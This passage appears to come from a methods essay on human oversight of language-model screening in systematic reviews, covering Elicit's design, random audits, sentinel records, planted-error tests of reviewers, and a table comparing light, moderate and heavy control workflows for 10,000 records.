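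In 2022, Ought wrote that it had based Elicit's architecture on supervising reasoning processes. Elicit launched its systematic review product in 2025 and, in a May 2026 post, still named process supervision among its "long-held beliefs". According to Elicit, the product now

- runs reproducible keyword searches alongside searches by meaning,
- gives a reason and supporting quotations for every screening decision,
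- can act as the second reviewer or support two human ones,
- links each extracted value to the text, table or figure it came from.

This is close to Ought's example. Xue and colleagues, who built a competing system, also report that Elicit's users can edit the proposed criteria and return to earlier steps. But the list above is a company's account of its own product, and it describes what users can inspect without showing whether they do.

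Some newer features make it easier to skip the inspection. Elicit's *Introducing Strict Screening and 80-Paper Reports* (2025) describes criteria that users can mark as strict, so that the software automatically excludes any paper that fails one. If the falls team had made "lives at home" strict, a single misreading of sheltered housing would have removed the trial. Customers can also now run reviews from their own software. Each result links to a page where a person can examine the work, but the review can finish without anyone opening that page.

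In an evaluation based on 58 published reviews, Elicit reported that its software kept 93.6% of relevant papers, and that about half of its wrong exclusions came from criteria the software had written badly. Inspecting the process seems worthwhile because a researcher could have prevented those exclusions by correcting the criteria before screening. The other half happened with acceptable criteria, so a team that approved every visible step would still have lost those papers. To find such errors, the team also has to test the results.

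### Random audits and planted errors

In a random audit, researchers recheck a sample of the records the model excluded to look for mistakes. A typical example is *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia*, a review that used Anthropic's Claude for screening. Two reviewers read all 24 records the model had proposed to keep or examine further. The team also rechecked a random 66 of the 663 it had proposed to exclude and found no mistakes. At a minute per record, the recheck took about an hour, but it could not rule out as many as 27 wrong exclusions, more than the 24 records the model had passed to the reviewers.

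An audit can also miss wrongly excluded records because the auditor knows that the model excluded every record in the sample and may expect to find no mistakes. The team can avoid this by mixing the sample with records the model kept and hiding the model's decisions. The auditor then has to judge each record independently, and the mixing takes almost no time.

Some teams check a model's screening against records they have already classified. In *Operative Indications for Lateral Compression Type 1 Pelvic Ring Injuries*, ChatGPT proposed excluding 304 of 420 records based on their titles. The single reviewer confirmed that it had kept every record on a list of "sentinels" chosen in advance, and reread 27 excluded titles that contained important terms. Checking sentinels takes little work, but the model may recognise well-known studies more easily than obscure ones.

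The same reviewer then approved all 77 exclusions that ChatGPT proposed from abstracts. The model may have been right every time, or the reviewer may have been too trusting. The team could find out which by planting errors. A colleague labels 20 certainly eligible records "exclude" and mixes them with the model's real exclusions. If the reviewer catches 18, the catch rate is 90% (95% confidence interval 68% to 99%), but if the reviewer catches only 4, the team can't rely on the check. The colleague must remove the false labels afterwards, which is easy only if the team has a good log.

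Planting 20 errors among 1,000 records adds 20 minutes of reading. It also raises the rate of wrong exclusions from one in 1,800 records to about one in 50, which may make it easier for the reviewer to stay alert. The measured catch rate may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. No review team appears to have published a test of this method with its own screeners, though experiments on automation bias use planted errors similarly.

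### One workflow for 10,000 records

A team can combine these designs in a single workflow and decide how much to read at each step:

1. People screen a random set of records without the model and use them to write and test the prompt.
2. The model marks each remaining record "keep", "uncertain" or "exclude", with a reason and quotation for each criterion.
3. The team mixes the kept and uncertain records with a random sample of exclusions, hides the model's answers, and screens the whole pile.
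4. People examine the disagreements. If these reveal a gap in the criteria, the team changes the prompt, tests it on new records and reruns it. The log keeps both versions.

Under heavy control, one person screens all 10,000 records before seeing any of the model's answers, and a second person settles the disagreements. The table uses the earlier example, in which 100 records are eligible and the model has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It also assumes that the model marks another 5% of records "uncertain" and that none of these is eligible.

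| Records people read | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's answers are visible | 500, by one person | 1,500, by two people | 10,000, by one person |
| Kept by the model | 1,031, by one person | 922, by two people | Already read |
| Marked "uncertain" | 475, by one person | 425, by two people | Already read |
| Random sample of exclusions | 500, by one person | 1,500, by one person | Already read |
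| Known eligible records mixed in as a test | None | 20 | 20 |
| Disagreements | None | None | About 1,000, by a second person |
| Different records read | 2,506 | 4,347 | 10,000 |
| Total readings | 2,506 | 7,214 | About 11,020 |
| Hours at a minute per reading | 42 | 120 | 184 |
| Eligible studies lost, on average | About 17 | About 6 | About 1 to 3 |

The last row uses the human miss rates from the 2020 trial. Without a model, one person would need 167 hours and miss about 13 eligible studies, and two people would need 333 hours and miss about 3. The hours exclude time spent on writing the prompt, discussing disagreements and any reruns.

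Under light control, the model loses about 5 of the 17 missing studies, and the person loses the other 12, nearly all by wrongly rejecting records that the model had kept. A second reader for the kept and uncertain records would add 25 hours and reduce the total loss to about 8. A team with spare hours should therefore use them for this before enlarging its audit. The audit can still warn the team if the model is much worse than they think, but even if a sample of 500 contains no missed studies, there could be up to 46 overall. The moderate version's sample of 1,500 reduces that limit to 12.

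The moderate version resembles the workflow of Hilkenmeier and colleagues, who have several people screen 10% to 20% of records first. In *Polyunsaturated Fatty Acid Supplementation in Multiple Sclerosis Management*, people assessed every record, as they would under heavy control, but the reviewer who checked the exclusions was verifying decisions GPT-5.5 had already made. In about the same reading time, that reviewer could have screened the records first and given the team an independent second opinion.

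Heavy control misses about as many studies as two human screeners, or fewer, and saves about 45% of their time. It is the safest of the three for a review that will inform a guideline, as the falls review did. With heavy control, a person would also have read the abstract of the sheltered housing trial before the model labelled its setting a care home.
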